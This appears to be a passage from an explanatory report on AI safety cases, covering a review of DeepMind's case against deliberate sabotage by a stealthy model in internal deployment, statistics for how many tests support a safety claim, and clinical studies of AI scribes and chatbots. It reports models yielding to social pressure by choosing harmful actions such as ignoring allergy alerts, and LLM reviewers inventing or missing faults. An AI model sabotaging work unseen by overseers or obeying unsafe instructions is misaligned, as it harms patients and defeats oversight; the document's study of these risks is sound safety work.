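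DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the case either. It had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms count as severe. The reviewers replied that whoever writes a case must still state which harms it covers. They are surely right, since nobody can check a limit that has not been defined. The reviewers had to define the term themselves, as a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills more than 100 people or injures thousands.

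The reviewers also found no model of the system or its setting. They couldn't tell whether "the model" meant Gemini alone or also the software that supplies its context, stores its memory and lets it run code. They drew up a plausible version of the system with 11 components, and DeepMind's tests covered one of them. "Internal deployment" could have meant deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, with about 185,000 employees.

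The case had no proper expiry condition. DeepMind expected it to hold for immediate successors to the model within four months, but gave no measurable sign that would end it sooner. The case depended on the model being bad at skills closely related to planning and awareness of context, which, the reviewers point out, a developer works hard to improve because customers want them.

The test results were also weaker evidence than they first appeared. Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness were variations on one problem, in which the model had to detect that finishing a task required editing a configuration file. The reviewers judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model could not reliably do such tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack situational awareness in use.

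DeepMind also relied on the premise that people under ordinary supervision cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers found little more than a short paragraph supporting it. They briefly mentioned a case at the bank Société Générale and gave two counterexamples that they considered especially clear. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, and in 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital cost more than $460 million. The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, and both incidents were accidents, whereas DeepMind was writing about deliberate sabotage. The CrowdStrike example still weakens the premise somewhat, because a saboteur whose work looked like an ordinary mistake might not need much stealth.

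Barrett and colleagues judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, although they could not establish whether DeepMind had used it to make one or meant it as research. If it was research, the missing engineering documents matter less. The reviewers praised DeepMind for openly setting out its argument and several of its own doubts, which made the review possible.

It is harder to tell how much Assurance 2.0 contributed. The reviewers say that many of their findings had already come up as doubts on the first reading, especially among the team's more experienced members. No second team reviewed the same case without the method, and Bloomfield, who helped invent it, co-wrote the review. The review is therefore rather weak evidence about Assurance 2.0, though it is good evidence about DeepMind's argument.

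### Sorting the twenty defeaters

An appendix to the review lists 20 defeaters and marks the 10 that DeepMind had already noted. Barrett and colleagues don't sort them by kind, so the counts below come from applying the three definitions above.

| Kind | Already noted by DeepMind | Added by the reviewers | Total | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | 5 | 4 | 9 | A model may act too fast for its overseers |
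| Undermining | 3 | 2 | 5 | The human results used for comparison are few and noisy |
| Undercutting | 2 | 4 | 6 | The tests covered the model without its tools and memory |

The categories in the last two rows are hard to separate. Five of the six undercutting defeaters concern whether the tests measured the right thing or set the right pass mark. Someone who treated those as doubts about the evidence would count 10 undermining defeaters and 1 undercutting. Bloomfield and Rushby avoid the problem by using only two kinds and classing inadequate evidence as undercutting. Their scheme would give 11 undercutting defeaters and 9 rebutting.

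Eleven of the defeaters concern DeepMind's theory of what a model needs to cause harm, eight concern the tests, and one concerns the top claim. More than half would therefore still apply even if the tests had been flawless.

The first column of numbers shows that DeepMind raised half of the objections itself. The reviewers' complaint about those is that DeepMind wrote them down but neither resolved them nor explained why the remaining risk was acceptable.

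There seems to be no published count of which objections reviewers raise most often against safety cases for language models. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts defeaters into seven broad categories, including logical fallacies, but it focuses on systems that combine software with physical machinery. Lee and colleagues counted what published AI cases leave out rather than reviewers' objections. The 20 defeaters here come from one case and one team, so they can't show what is typical.

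### What carries over to a narrow use

The objections about stealth barely apply to a scribe, whose likely failures are ordinary mistakes. The four main findings about how DeepMind wrote its case apply almost unchanged. A supplier might test its scribe on family doctors' consultations and then claim that it is "safe for clinical use", which is the same mismatch between claim and evidence. "Clinically significant error" needs a definition as much as "severe harm" does. A test of the language model alone leaves out the microphone, the speech recognition and the software that files the note. If the supplier can replace the model overnight, the case needs a condition that ends it when the model is replaced.

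The most useful finding may be that DeepMind assumed human supervision would work and offered little evidence for it. A reviewer of a scribe's safety case should look for the same gap wherever the argument depends on a clinician catching mistakes.

A narrower deployment can also inherit the gaps in a general model's safety case. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagined a company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write some of the robots' code. They used DeepMind's safety case as a ready-made component of the company's own. They concluded that customers would benefit from such component cases but that developers of the most advanced models do not currently supply them. A hospital is in a similar position, since it can question the supplier of its AI scribe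 but probably not the company that trained the underlying model.

### Confirmation bias

People who write safety cases usually want to conclude that the system is safe. Nancy Leveson, who wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), is the best-known critic of the method on these grounds. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias, in which people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, among the main problems she raises.

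The usual example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod lost in 2006. Haddon-Cave, who wrote the official review, called its safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed the key dangers. MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* cites the review as naming the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the loss. Haddon-Cave's own advice was milder. He wanted people to remember that safety cases are for managing risk, which suggests he thought a better safety case was possible.

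Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, wrote that researchers had shown an unbiased safety case to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider the objection about bias credible, though they reject some other objections to safety cases because they rest on false premises, such as that engineers only write them at the end of a project.

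Defenders of the method reply that a team can organise its work to counteract the bias. Outside reviewers help, and Barrett and colleagues followed Leveson's advice to try to show that the system was unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that good external reviewers are a defence, but note that they tend to arrive late and only occasionally, so the two want authors to search for defeaters from the start, record them and consider counter-cases.

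However, a record of defeaters is easy to abuse. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) warn of "defeater hacking", in which an author makes a case look robust by omitting objections, misclassifying them, or picking convenient ones. A case that answers twenty trivial objections well can look more impressive than one that partially answers a serious objection. Gohar and colleagues also found that several defeaters in the literature were too vague to use and amounted to "Unless it doesn't work."

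Gohar and colleagues propose a standard card for each defeater, based on a survey of 46 papers. The author must record who raised the objection, which claim it affects, why it matters, when and where it arises, and what the team did about it. In one example, a drone's sensors disagree in poor visibility, so it may miss another aircraft. The card lists a fix that keeps the camera from pointing too near the sun, the airframes that can't use it, and the residual risk that several sensors fail at once. This is much more useful than a box marked "resolved". But the card doesn't cover objections the author never wrote down, and Gohar and colleagues accept that hacking remains possible. A hospital should therefore write its own short list of the worst things that could go wrong before reading a supplier's list, then check which ones the supplier missed.

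### Whether safety cases improve safety

The evidence that safety cases make systems safer is weak. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) cites two explanations from Sujan and Habli: statistically meaningful data on what a safety case changes is hard to get, and industries write safety cases so differently that researchers can't easily tell which part of the process, or of the surrounding culture, has an effect. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out that whether most other safety activities make systems safer is also an open question.

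The remedies for confirmation bias have no better support. Bloomfield and Rushby reported "some success" in training engineers and managers, Gohar and colleagues tried their cards on two examples and left user studies for later, and the DeepMind review is a single case. It seems very likely that a hostile reader will find some mistakes the author missed, but it is less clear whether correcting them prevents harm.

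Narrow uses of language models might be a good place to test whether safety cases reduce errors. Errors in clinical notes, unlike plane crashes, are common enough to measure. Researchers could ask some clinics to write and defend a full safety case for their AI scribe, have others follow a checklist, and compare the errors that reach patients' records.

### Language models as reviewers

Safety cases can run to hundreds of pages, so researchers have tried using language models to review them. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) gave four models four assurance cases, including one for a pump that lets patients control their own pain relief. The models reviewed each case against four criteria, with three styles of prompt and five runs of each, which produced 960 reviews. One of the researchers graded every review from 1 (best) to 5.

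The models were better at checking the format than at criticising the argument. With step-by-step instructions and a worked example, DeepSeek-R1, the best of the four overall, averaged 1.9 for usefulness when checking the format and 3.0 when looking for defeaters. With the simplest prompts, the models tended to give generic advice.

The models also invented faults. Two claims in the pump's case had the same label, and Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both lacked support when only one did. Models sometimes referred to parts of a case that did not exist, or objected to supporting documents merely because the researchers had not supplied them. They also missed real faults, including some claims that the authors had marked as unfinished. Invented faults waste an expert's time, but missed faults are worse if the expert assumes that a case is sound because the model reported no problems.

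The four models' scores for a case seldom agreed. On 9 of the 12 combinations of criterion and prompt, they agreed less than chance would predict. A developer could exploit this by showing a regulator only the most favorable review.

All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones would probably do much better. A more lasting problem with the study's design is that Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of the faults in each case, so they couldn't calculate what share the models found. A study could fix this by planting known faults in a sound case, then counting how many of them a model catches and how many nonexistent faults it reports.

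Human graders are not very consistent either. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, re-examined 171 model-written defeaters for a car's cruise control and a protection system at CERN, the particle physics laboratory. Two safety experts had scored how well each defeater explained what was wrong, where and why. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement was at most 0.442. For the "why" part of the cruise control defeaters it was slightly below zero, partly because both experts gave mostly top marks, which makes agreement by chance more likely. Rohlinger and colleagues trained software on the defeaters that the experts had scored alike. The software grades more consistently, but its standards come from the same two people, so it can't show whether a defeater matters for safety.

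Automating safety cases could also make them less effective at getting people to think through the risks, which is one of the main reasons for writing them. In their paper on understanding, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues worry that AI-generated documents can look coherent even when nobody involved understands the system. They want the person who approves a deployment to show that they can explain the case, predict what the system will do, and challenge and revise the argument. They devised tests of these abilities but have not yet tried them on anyone.

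## How many test cases are enough

A safety case can seem sound on a careful reading and still rest on too few tests. Suppose clinicians check 300 of the imaginary practice's draft notes and find no false drug allergies. The scribe could still be writing a false allergy into almost 1 note in 100, or about 500 of the practice's 50,000 notes a year.

### The rule of three

If the scribe makes the error in a proportion p of notes, each note has a 1 − p chance of being free of it. If the notes are independent, the chance that n notes are all free of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. A scribe with a 1% error rate would therefore pass a test of 300 notes without making the error about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰).

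Statisticians usually rule out any error rate that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time, and they call the highest remaining rate the 95% upper bound. For n test cases and an error rate of p, setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

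| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Errors in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Medicine has used the rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it for side effects that no trial patient had. The article also points out that the rule can overstate the frequency of a side effect nobody has seen. The bound is the highest rate that the test hasn't ruled out, and the true rate may be far lower.

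Under the rule, some of Asgari and colleagues' results are weaker evidence than they first appear. Their experiment 11 produced no major omissions in 25 notes, but the upper bound for 25 clean notes is 11%, which is above the practice's limit of 5 per 100. The practice would need 59 clean notes to get the bound below 5%.

The 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7 if the testers find one error and 6.3 if they find two. In Experiment 8, one of 25 notes contained a major invention, which is compatible with a rate of almost 18%. To show that major inventions occur in fewer than 2 notes per 100, the practice needs to test 149 notes if none contains a major invention, 236 if one does, or 313 if two do.

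The smallest of these tests also often rejects good products. A scribe with a true error rate of 1%, half the permitted maximum, would produce 149 clean notes in a row only 22% of the time. A larger sample that allows a few errors gives such a scribe a better chance of passing, without making a bad scribe more likely to pass.

### Repeated runs of one scenario

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent, so a team with only 100 recorded consultations cannot run each one ten times and count the runs as 1,000 tests. Language models can give different answers to the same input, but a scribe that handles a consultation correctly once will probably do so again, so the other nine runs add little.

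The usual correction divides the number of runs by a "design effect":

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ measures how alike the runs of one scenario are. Repeats are as informative as new scenarios when ρ is 0 and add nothing when ρ is 1, because every repeat then gives the same result. With 100 scenarios, ten runs each and a ρ of 0.5, the effective sample is 1,000 / 5.5, or about 182. If no run failed, the upper bound would be roughly 1.7% rather than 0.3%. Even unlimited repeats of the same 100 scenarios would not raise the effective sample above 200.

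A ρ of 0.5 may be optimistic. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 programming problems and ran each problem five times with each of two prompts. The typical model's ρ was 0.74, and a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of problems. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the typical model's confidence interval by only 14%. They recommend running each problem two or three times to measure how much results vary, and spending the rest of the budget on new problems. They ran the models with little randomness, so repeated runs might be more useful at more random settings.

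When a model's sampling randomness is set very low, repeating a test case adds almost no information. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, has 225 short scenarios and 6,750 runs. The paper calculates that treating the runs as independent would make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. The same problem arises when a model grades each answer several times. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item on one benchmark carried only as much information as between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

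Asgari and colleagues' 450 notes also overlap, because they all came from the same 25 consultations. With 18 notes per consultation and a ρ of 0.5, they would count as about 47 independent notes. Nobody has measured ρ for those notes. A team whose tests all pass can't measure it from its own results, because the results don't vary. It has to use a value from a similar test or assume ρ is 1 and count only the scenarios.

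### What two clinical evaluations can support

In *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models in Vascular Surgery Cases*, Wijetunga, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 42 fictional cases and gave each case once to each of three models. A panel of surgeons and trainees called a plan unsafe if following any part of it could reasonably be expected to cause serious harm. The intervals below are calculated from the counts.

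| Model | Unsafe plans out of 42 | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 7.1% | 1.5% to 19.5% |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 11.9% | 4% to 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 10 | 23.8% | 12% to 39% |

The intervals are wide, and the differences between the models were not statistically significant. Claude's true rate of unsafe plans on cases like these could be one in 60 or nearly one in five, and a hospital would probably treat a product with the lower rate very differently from one with the higher rate.

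The overall rates also hide a much worse result for one group of patients. Five of the cases involved acute limb ischaemia, a sudden loss of blood supply to an arm or leg. Of the models' 15 plans for these cases, 8 were unsafe, compared with 9 of the 111 plans for other conditions. (These counts add up to 17 unsafe plans, but the rates by model imply 18, and Wijetunga and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.) The problem didn't show in the average quality scores, which were about 83% for limb ischaemia and between 81% and 86% for the other conditions.

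If the 15 plans were independent, the unsafe rate for limb ischaemia would be somewhere between 27% and 79%. But the three models answered the same five cases, and six of the ten unsafe suggestions were the same mistake, actively rewarming the limb, so the true uncertainty is greater. Wijetunga and colleagues rightly call the finding a hypothesis to test on more cases, but it is a good enough reason not to use these models for such patients in the meantime. Showing later that a better model produces unsafe plans in under 1% of limb ischaemia cases would take 299 such cases with no unsafe plans. With the study's mix of conditions, that would mean writing about 2,500 cases in all.

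The second evaluation, *Conversational Large Language Models for Vestibular Diagnosis in Outpatient Clinics* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested a model that questions real patients with dizziness, with a nurse relaying the questions and answers. Across five centres in China, the model agreed with the specialist's final diagnosis in 140 of 176 patients (80%, confidence interval 73% to 85%). Separately, the team gave ten models 227 written histories and reran nine of the models three times. Accuracy varied by at most 2.2 percentage points between runs. The team rightly treated the reruns as a check on stability and kept the sample size at 227.

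The 80% also depends on who comes to the clinic. The model was right about 43 of 44 patients with a common positional vertigo, but only 19 of 28 with a chronic form of dizziness. Agreement at individual centres ranged from 63% to 89%, partly because the centre with the lowest figure had no patients with the positional vertigo.

Two specialists reviewed the 36 disagreements and found none in which the model had mistaken a dangerous cause, such as one in the brain, for a harmless one. By the rule of three, zero such mistakes in 176 visits gives an upper bound of about 1.7% on their rate. However, only one patient had a final diagnosis of "nonperipheral vertigo", the category that would include a stroke. The model got that patient right, but with one success in one attempt, the exact upper bound on the rate of missed cases is 95%, so the study shows almost nothing about how often the model would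 miss a stroke. Lu and colleagues warn that serious conditions were too rare in their clinics for the absence of such errors to be reassuring elsewhere.

### How far testing can go

Engineers met this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered aircraft software whose allowed probability of failure on a ten-hour flight is one in a billion. They calculated that a tester running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years.

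Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They calculated that, for an observer with no other information, a system that has run for a time t₀ without failing has a t₀ / (t₀ + t) chance of lasting a further time t, and so only an even chance of lasting as long again. Counting notes instead of hours, a scribe with 300 clean notes has an even chance of producing another 300, and a 0.6% chance of getting through the practice's next 50,000.

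Clean results also become less informative as the failure gets rarer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares two hypothetical models on a test of 520 prompts, where one model fails half as often as the other. If their failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result is about 14 times as likely from the safer model. At 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result would less than double the odds in favour of the safer model if the worse model's failure rate were below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that for harms that rare, developers should stop building bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

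A scribe is easier to test than an aircraft. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that run slowly in use but that testers can run quickly, and a doctor's surgery produces a few dozen notes a day while a computer can draft thousands. Checking the notes is the bottleneck. At the £5 per note that Asgari and colleagues' checkers received, checking 300 notes once costs £1,500 and checking 30,000 once costs £150,000, which a national supplier could afford but a family practice could not.

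Automatic checking is cheaper, but the result is only as good as the checker. Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They observed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubt was now whether the test software and its marking could be trusted. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the money available.

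Another option is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so the plant needs separate protection as well. But safeguards tend to fail together. Engineers found that programs written by separate teams to do the same job failed on the same inputs more often than they would by chance, because some inputs are hard for everyone. A second model that checks the scribe's notes might misinterpret the same mumbled sentence that the scribe did.

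### Getting more from fewer tests

A team can test the dangerous cases more heavily. If 1 consultation in 100 mentions a relative's drug allergy, and the scribe records false allergies only in those consultations, a random sample of 300 would include about three such consultations. If the practice instead tests 300 of them and finds no false allergies, the rate among them is below 1%. Because they make up only 1% of consultations, the overall rate is below 1 in 10,000. Showing that with a random sample would have taken 30,000 notes.

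This saving assumes that the practice knows how common these consultations are and that the error doesn't happen anywhere else. If the scribe sometimes invents an allergy when nobody has mentioned one, the 300 tests will miss it. A stratified test reduces this risk by sampling every group, including ordinary consultations, and weighting each group's result by its share of real use. Without the weighting, a test set full of hard cases makes the average failure rate look too high.

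Importance sampling is a more general version of the same idea. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes it as oversampling the inputs most likely to cause failures and then reweighting them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies it to a model's outputs instead. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, collect harmful answers from it, and calculate how often the original would give them. This works only if the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original, and it requires access to the model's internals, which a hospital rarely has.

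Prior evidence can also replace some of the testing. The simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's Bayesian formula adds earlier experience, equivalent to b clean notes, to the n clean notes from the new test. The scribe then has an even chance of writing another b + n clean notes in a row. To claim an even chance of 30,000 clean notes after testing 300, the practice needs earlier evidence equivalent to 29,700, so almost all of its confidence would come from that evidence.

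Such evidence might come from a previous version of the scribe, but then the practice is assuming that the new version is similar enough. Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted way to measure that similarity for software. A supplier's good record doesn't add much either. If its last five products all met a standard and nothing else is known, the chance that the sixth will too is 6 in 7 by their formula.

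A third approach is to extrapolate from near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test request would produce a harmful answer, even when the model usually refused. They took the ten requests with the highest probabilities, fitted a straight line to them on a transformed scale, and extended the line to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of requests. Repeated runs help here because they show which scenarios come close to failing.

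Using between 100 and 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues predicted the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. That is impressive for such a long extrapolation, but too rough to show that a product meets a strict pass mark. The method assumes that the ten highest values already follow the pattern of the extreme cases and that real requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. The paper acknowledges that people trying to misuse a model may change their requests in response to it. A medical practice using the method to forecast false allergies in its notes would also need software to mark them, since 100 drafts of each of 1,000 recordings is 100,000 notes.

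Finally, the practice can start small and widen use as results come in. After 300 clean notes, it might allow 3,000 more and have someone check them all. At the upper bound of just under 1%, those would contain about 30 false allergies. If the checkers find none, the bound falls to about 0.1%, so the practice could allow 30,000 more notes, ten times as many, with the worst case still about 30 false allergies.

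This plan assumes that the checkers catch the errors, that later patients resemble earlier ones, and that the product doesn't change. Even a repair at least partly restarts the count, because it can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini note that only a long run without failures can show that it hasn't. In 2011 they accepted that some systems might begin work under less strict requirements, provided that everyone treats this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk. The first patients bear more of the uncertainty than later ones and should probably be told so.

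### When a small sample is enough

Refuting a safety claim usually takes far fewer tests than supporting one. A single genuine failure disproves a claim that the system cannot fail in that way, and if it appears within a few tests, it is also strong evidence against a claim that such failures are very rare. If a supplier claims at most 1 error in 10,000 notes and a hospital finds one in its first 100, either the claim is wrong or the hospital has seen an event with at most about a 1% chance.

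The vascular surgery study was too small to show that any of the models was safe, but it was large enough to reject some claims. If Claude's true rate of unsafe plans were 1%, three or more in 42 cases would occur less than 1% of the time. The two simulated visits in the Ontario audit support a similar conclusion. If every scribe invented information in 1% of notes, the audit would have caught fewer than one of the 20 scribes on average, but it caught nine. Unless those two visits were far harder than usual, the scribes as a group invented information in well over 1% of notes.

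What a failure proves depends on how the tester found it. If an expert spends a week trying to trick a scribe into prescribing and succeeds once, the claim that it cannot prescribe is false. But that success is little evidence of how often the scribe would prescribe in an ordinary clinic, because the expert chose inputs to make it fail.

A small sample with no failures can also be enough when the harm is so minor that a higher error rate is acceptable. Thirty notes without a formatting error put the rate below about 10%, and a practice might reasonably accept that for a fault a doctor can see and fix in seconds.

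## Which prompts were tested

If checkers find no false allergies in 3,000 draft notes, the rule of three puts the error rate below 0.1%, but only for notes like those 3,000. If the supplier made all the recordings in quiet rooms with patients who took one medicine each, the result is weak evidence about a practice whose patients are mostly over 80 and take nine medicines each.

Prompt coverage is how well the inputs in a test represent the inputs the system will receive in use. For a chatbot, the input includes the user's message, the conversation so far and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). For a scribe, the input also includes the recorded consultation.

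### A failure rate belongs to a mix of inputs

Divide the inputs into k types. If type i makes up a share wᵢ of real use, and the system fails on a proportion fᵢ of that type, the overall failure rate is

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

Suppose the practice's supplier finds a major invention in 1% of notes on simple consultations, and in 20% of notes on consultations where the doctor changes several medicines. The second type made up 5% of the supplier's test, so R was 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%, just inside the practice's limit of 2 per 100. But the practice has many elderly patients, and its doctors change several medicines in 40% of consultations. With the same scribe, its rate would be 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 20% = 8.6%, more than four times as high. Testing ten times as many notes in the supplier's mix would have made the 1.95% estimate more precise, but would not have corrected for the practice's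 different mix.

The mix of questions changes the overall failure rate less when the failure rates for each type are closer together. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 answered patients' questions about breathing problems. It under-triaged 7 of 150 (4.7%), recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. The rate was 8% for the 50 high-risk questions and 3% for the other 100. At these rates, a service would have an overall rate of about 3.3% if 5% of its questions were high-risk, and 7% if 80% were.

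An untested type could have a failure rate as high as 100%. If it makes up 3% of use, it could add up to 3 percentage points to R, which would exceed the practice's limit even if the scribe never failed on anything else. The practice has to test that type or put it outside the non-use boundary.

### What can differ from the test

The table lists eight ways in which real inputs can differ from test inputs, with examples for a chatbot that advises patients.

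| What varies | Example |
|---|---|
| Wording | "My chest feels tight" instead of "shortness of breath on exertion" |
| The user's role | A nurse or a daughter writes instead of the patient |
| Language and dialect | The patient switches between English and Punjabi |
| Missing information | The patient forgets to mention having diabetes |
| Long conversations | The worrying symptom came up twenty messages ago |
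| Pressure from the user | The patient insists that it is only a cold |
| Hostile input | Someone poses as a doctor to obtain opioids |
| Model and system prompt | The supplier replaces the model overnight |

Changing the user's role can matter even when the medical facts stay the same. Gökmen, Maden and Zengin (2026) wrote 80 fictional cases for *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes*. Of these, 24 contained a reason for urgent care, such as a suspected joint infection. They gave each case to ChatGPT three times, once each with instructions to answer a patient, a general physician and an orthopaedic specialist. Two surgeons then graded the 240 responses without knowing which instructions ChatGPT had received.

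ChatGPT failed to recommend timely urgent care in 10 of the 24 urgent cases when answering a patient, 6 when answering a general physician and 3 when answering a specialist. The pooled rate of 26% would apply only to a service that all three groups used equally. For a service for patients, the relevant rate is 42% (10 of 24).

The samples are small. The gap between patients and general physicians could easily be chance (p = 0.36), and the gap between patients and specialists is borderline (p = 0.049). The experiment also varied the instructions more than the way people write. The "patient" version contained the same examination findings as the others, whereas real patients would have described their shoulders quite differently.

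Wording affects some models more than others. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* compared models' advice on unruptured brain aneurysms with a specialist team's decisions. Gemini recommended treatment too often when the case was written in the third person, but not when it seemed to be written by the patient. ChatGPT recommended treatment too often in every version, and Claude showed no significant bias toward or against treatment in any. A supplier therefore can't rely on someone else's wording test of a different model.

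The choice of output to measure can also change which model looks most stable. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* reports that when demographic details were added to dental X-ray cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its treatment plan in 2% of comparisons and GPT-5.4 did so in 9%. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its diagnosis in 14% of comparisons, against 7% for GPT-5.4.

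Some tests deliberately exclude prompts with missing information. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) required every message to contain all the facts needed for the right answer, so it couldn't test whether a chatbot would notice that a patient had left something out. The chatbots' stated confidence didn't help answer that question either, because it was high for all 23 of the emergencies they under-triaged.

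Language gets little attention. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, a review of 187 studies, found that only 24 tested more than one language.

### Pressure from colleagues and users

*Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on hospital tasks in which someone asked for something unsafe, such as ignoring an allergy alert. The model had to choose one of four actions, two of them unsafe. Some prompts were neutral, while others applied one of six kinds of social pressure based on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, such as an order from a superior. Some prompts also included a one-sentence reminder to verify or escalate anything that conflicted with policy or patient safety. The models produced about 10.1 million answers.

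| Share of harmful choices | Without the reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral request | 14.3% | 8.3% |
| Order from a superior | 16.0% | 9.6% |

The 9.6% and 16.0% rates were both measured under pressure, and the difference between them comes from the reminder. An order from a superior had the largest effect of the six but added less than 2 percentage points. Omar and colleagues' exact figures need some caution, because their overall averages (16.6% without the reminder and 10.1% with it) are higher than the highest rates they report for any single condition.

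The source of the cases mattered much more than the pressure. Models made harmful choices in 8.1% of answers on invented cases and 30.0% of answers on cases built from real discharge instructions. The overall rate of 11.7% is close to the rate for invented cases because only about a sixth of the answers were on cases built from real instructions.

Omar and colleagues suggest that unsafe requests look more legitimate in real documents. That may be right, but the requests themselves were still invented. In one, a patient's record calls for blood tests within a week, and somebody asks the model not to arrange them, to reduce workload. Models may be more likely to comply with that than with a request to treat someone without consent. If so, the realism of the text would explain little of the gap.

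Other forms of pressure have larger effects. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) tested GPT-4o, now an old model, on 216 cases it had previously answered correctly. The model switched to a wrong answer in 1.4% of cases when told that one physician favoured a specific wrong answer, and in 22.0% when told that three did. A test with only one physician would therefore have made the model look almost unaffected by this kind of pressure.

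Telling GPT-4o that a current guideline supported its original answer cut the rate at which it switched answers to between 0 and 1.3%. GPT-4o never looked the guideline up, so a made-up one would presumably have worked too. Anyone who claims in a safety case that a model resists pressure should therefore state who applied the pressure and what they said.

The same problem exists outside medicine. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine models formed estimates for a human auditor under pressure from a superior, a peer or the client being audited. Auditors routinely deal with clients who want a favourable figure, so an audit firm that tested a model only on neutral requests would leave out some of the inputs the model would normally receive.

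Hostile input needs a separate test in which people deliberately attack the system, as red-teamers did with Doctronic, an AI service that renews prescriptions in Utah.

### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues had tested it on 60 written cases (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They ran each case in 16 versions, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care such as lack of insurance, and whether the patient passed on a misleading opinion such as a friend's reassurance. Every prompt told the chatbot to answer with a single letter, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), even if it would normally ask questions first.

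ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%), the result that made the news. In all 33, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

Those 64 responses came from only four cases, each involving either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues added stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, and ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Pooling the two sets gives an under-triage rate of 17%. The same reviewer remarked in the journal's *Peer Review File* that the combined results looked better than the paper had first suggested. But 17% is no better than 52% as an estimate for real use, because both depend on how many cases of each emergency the researchers wrote.

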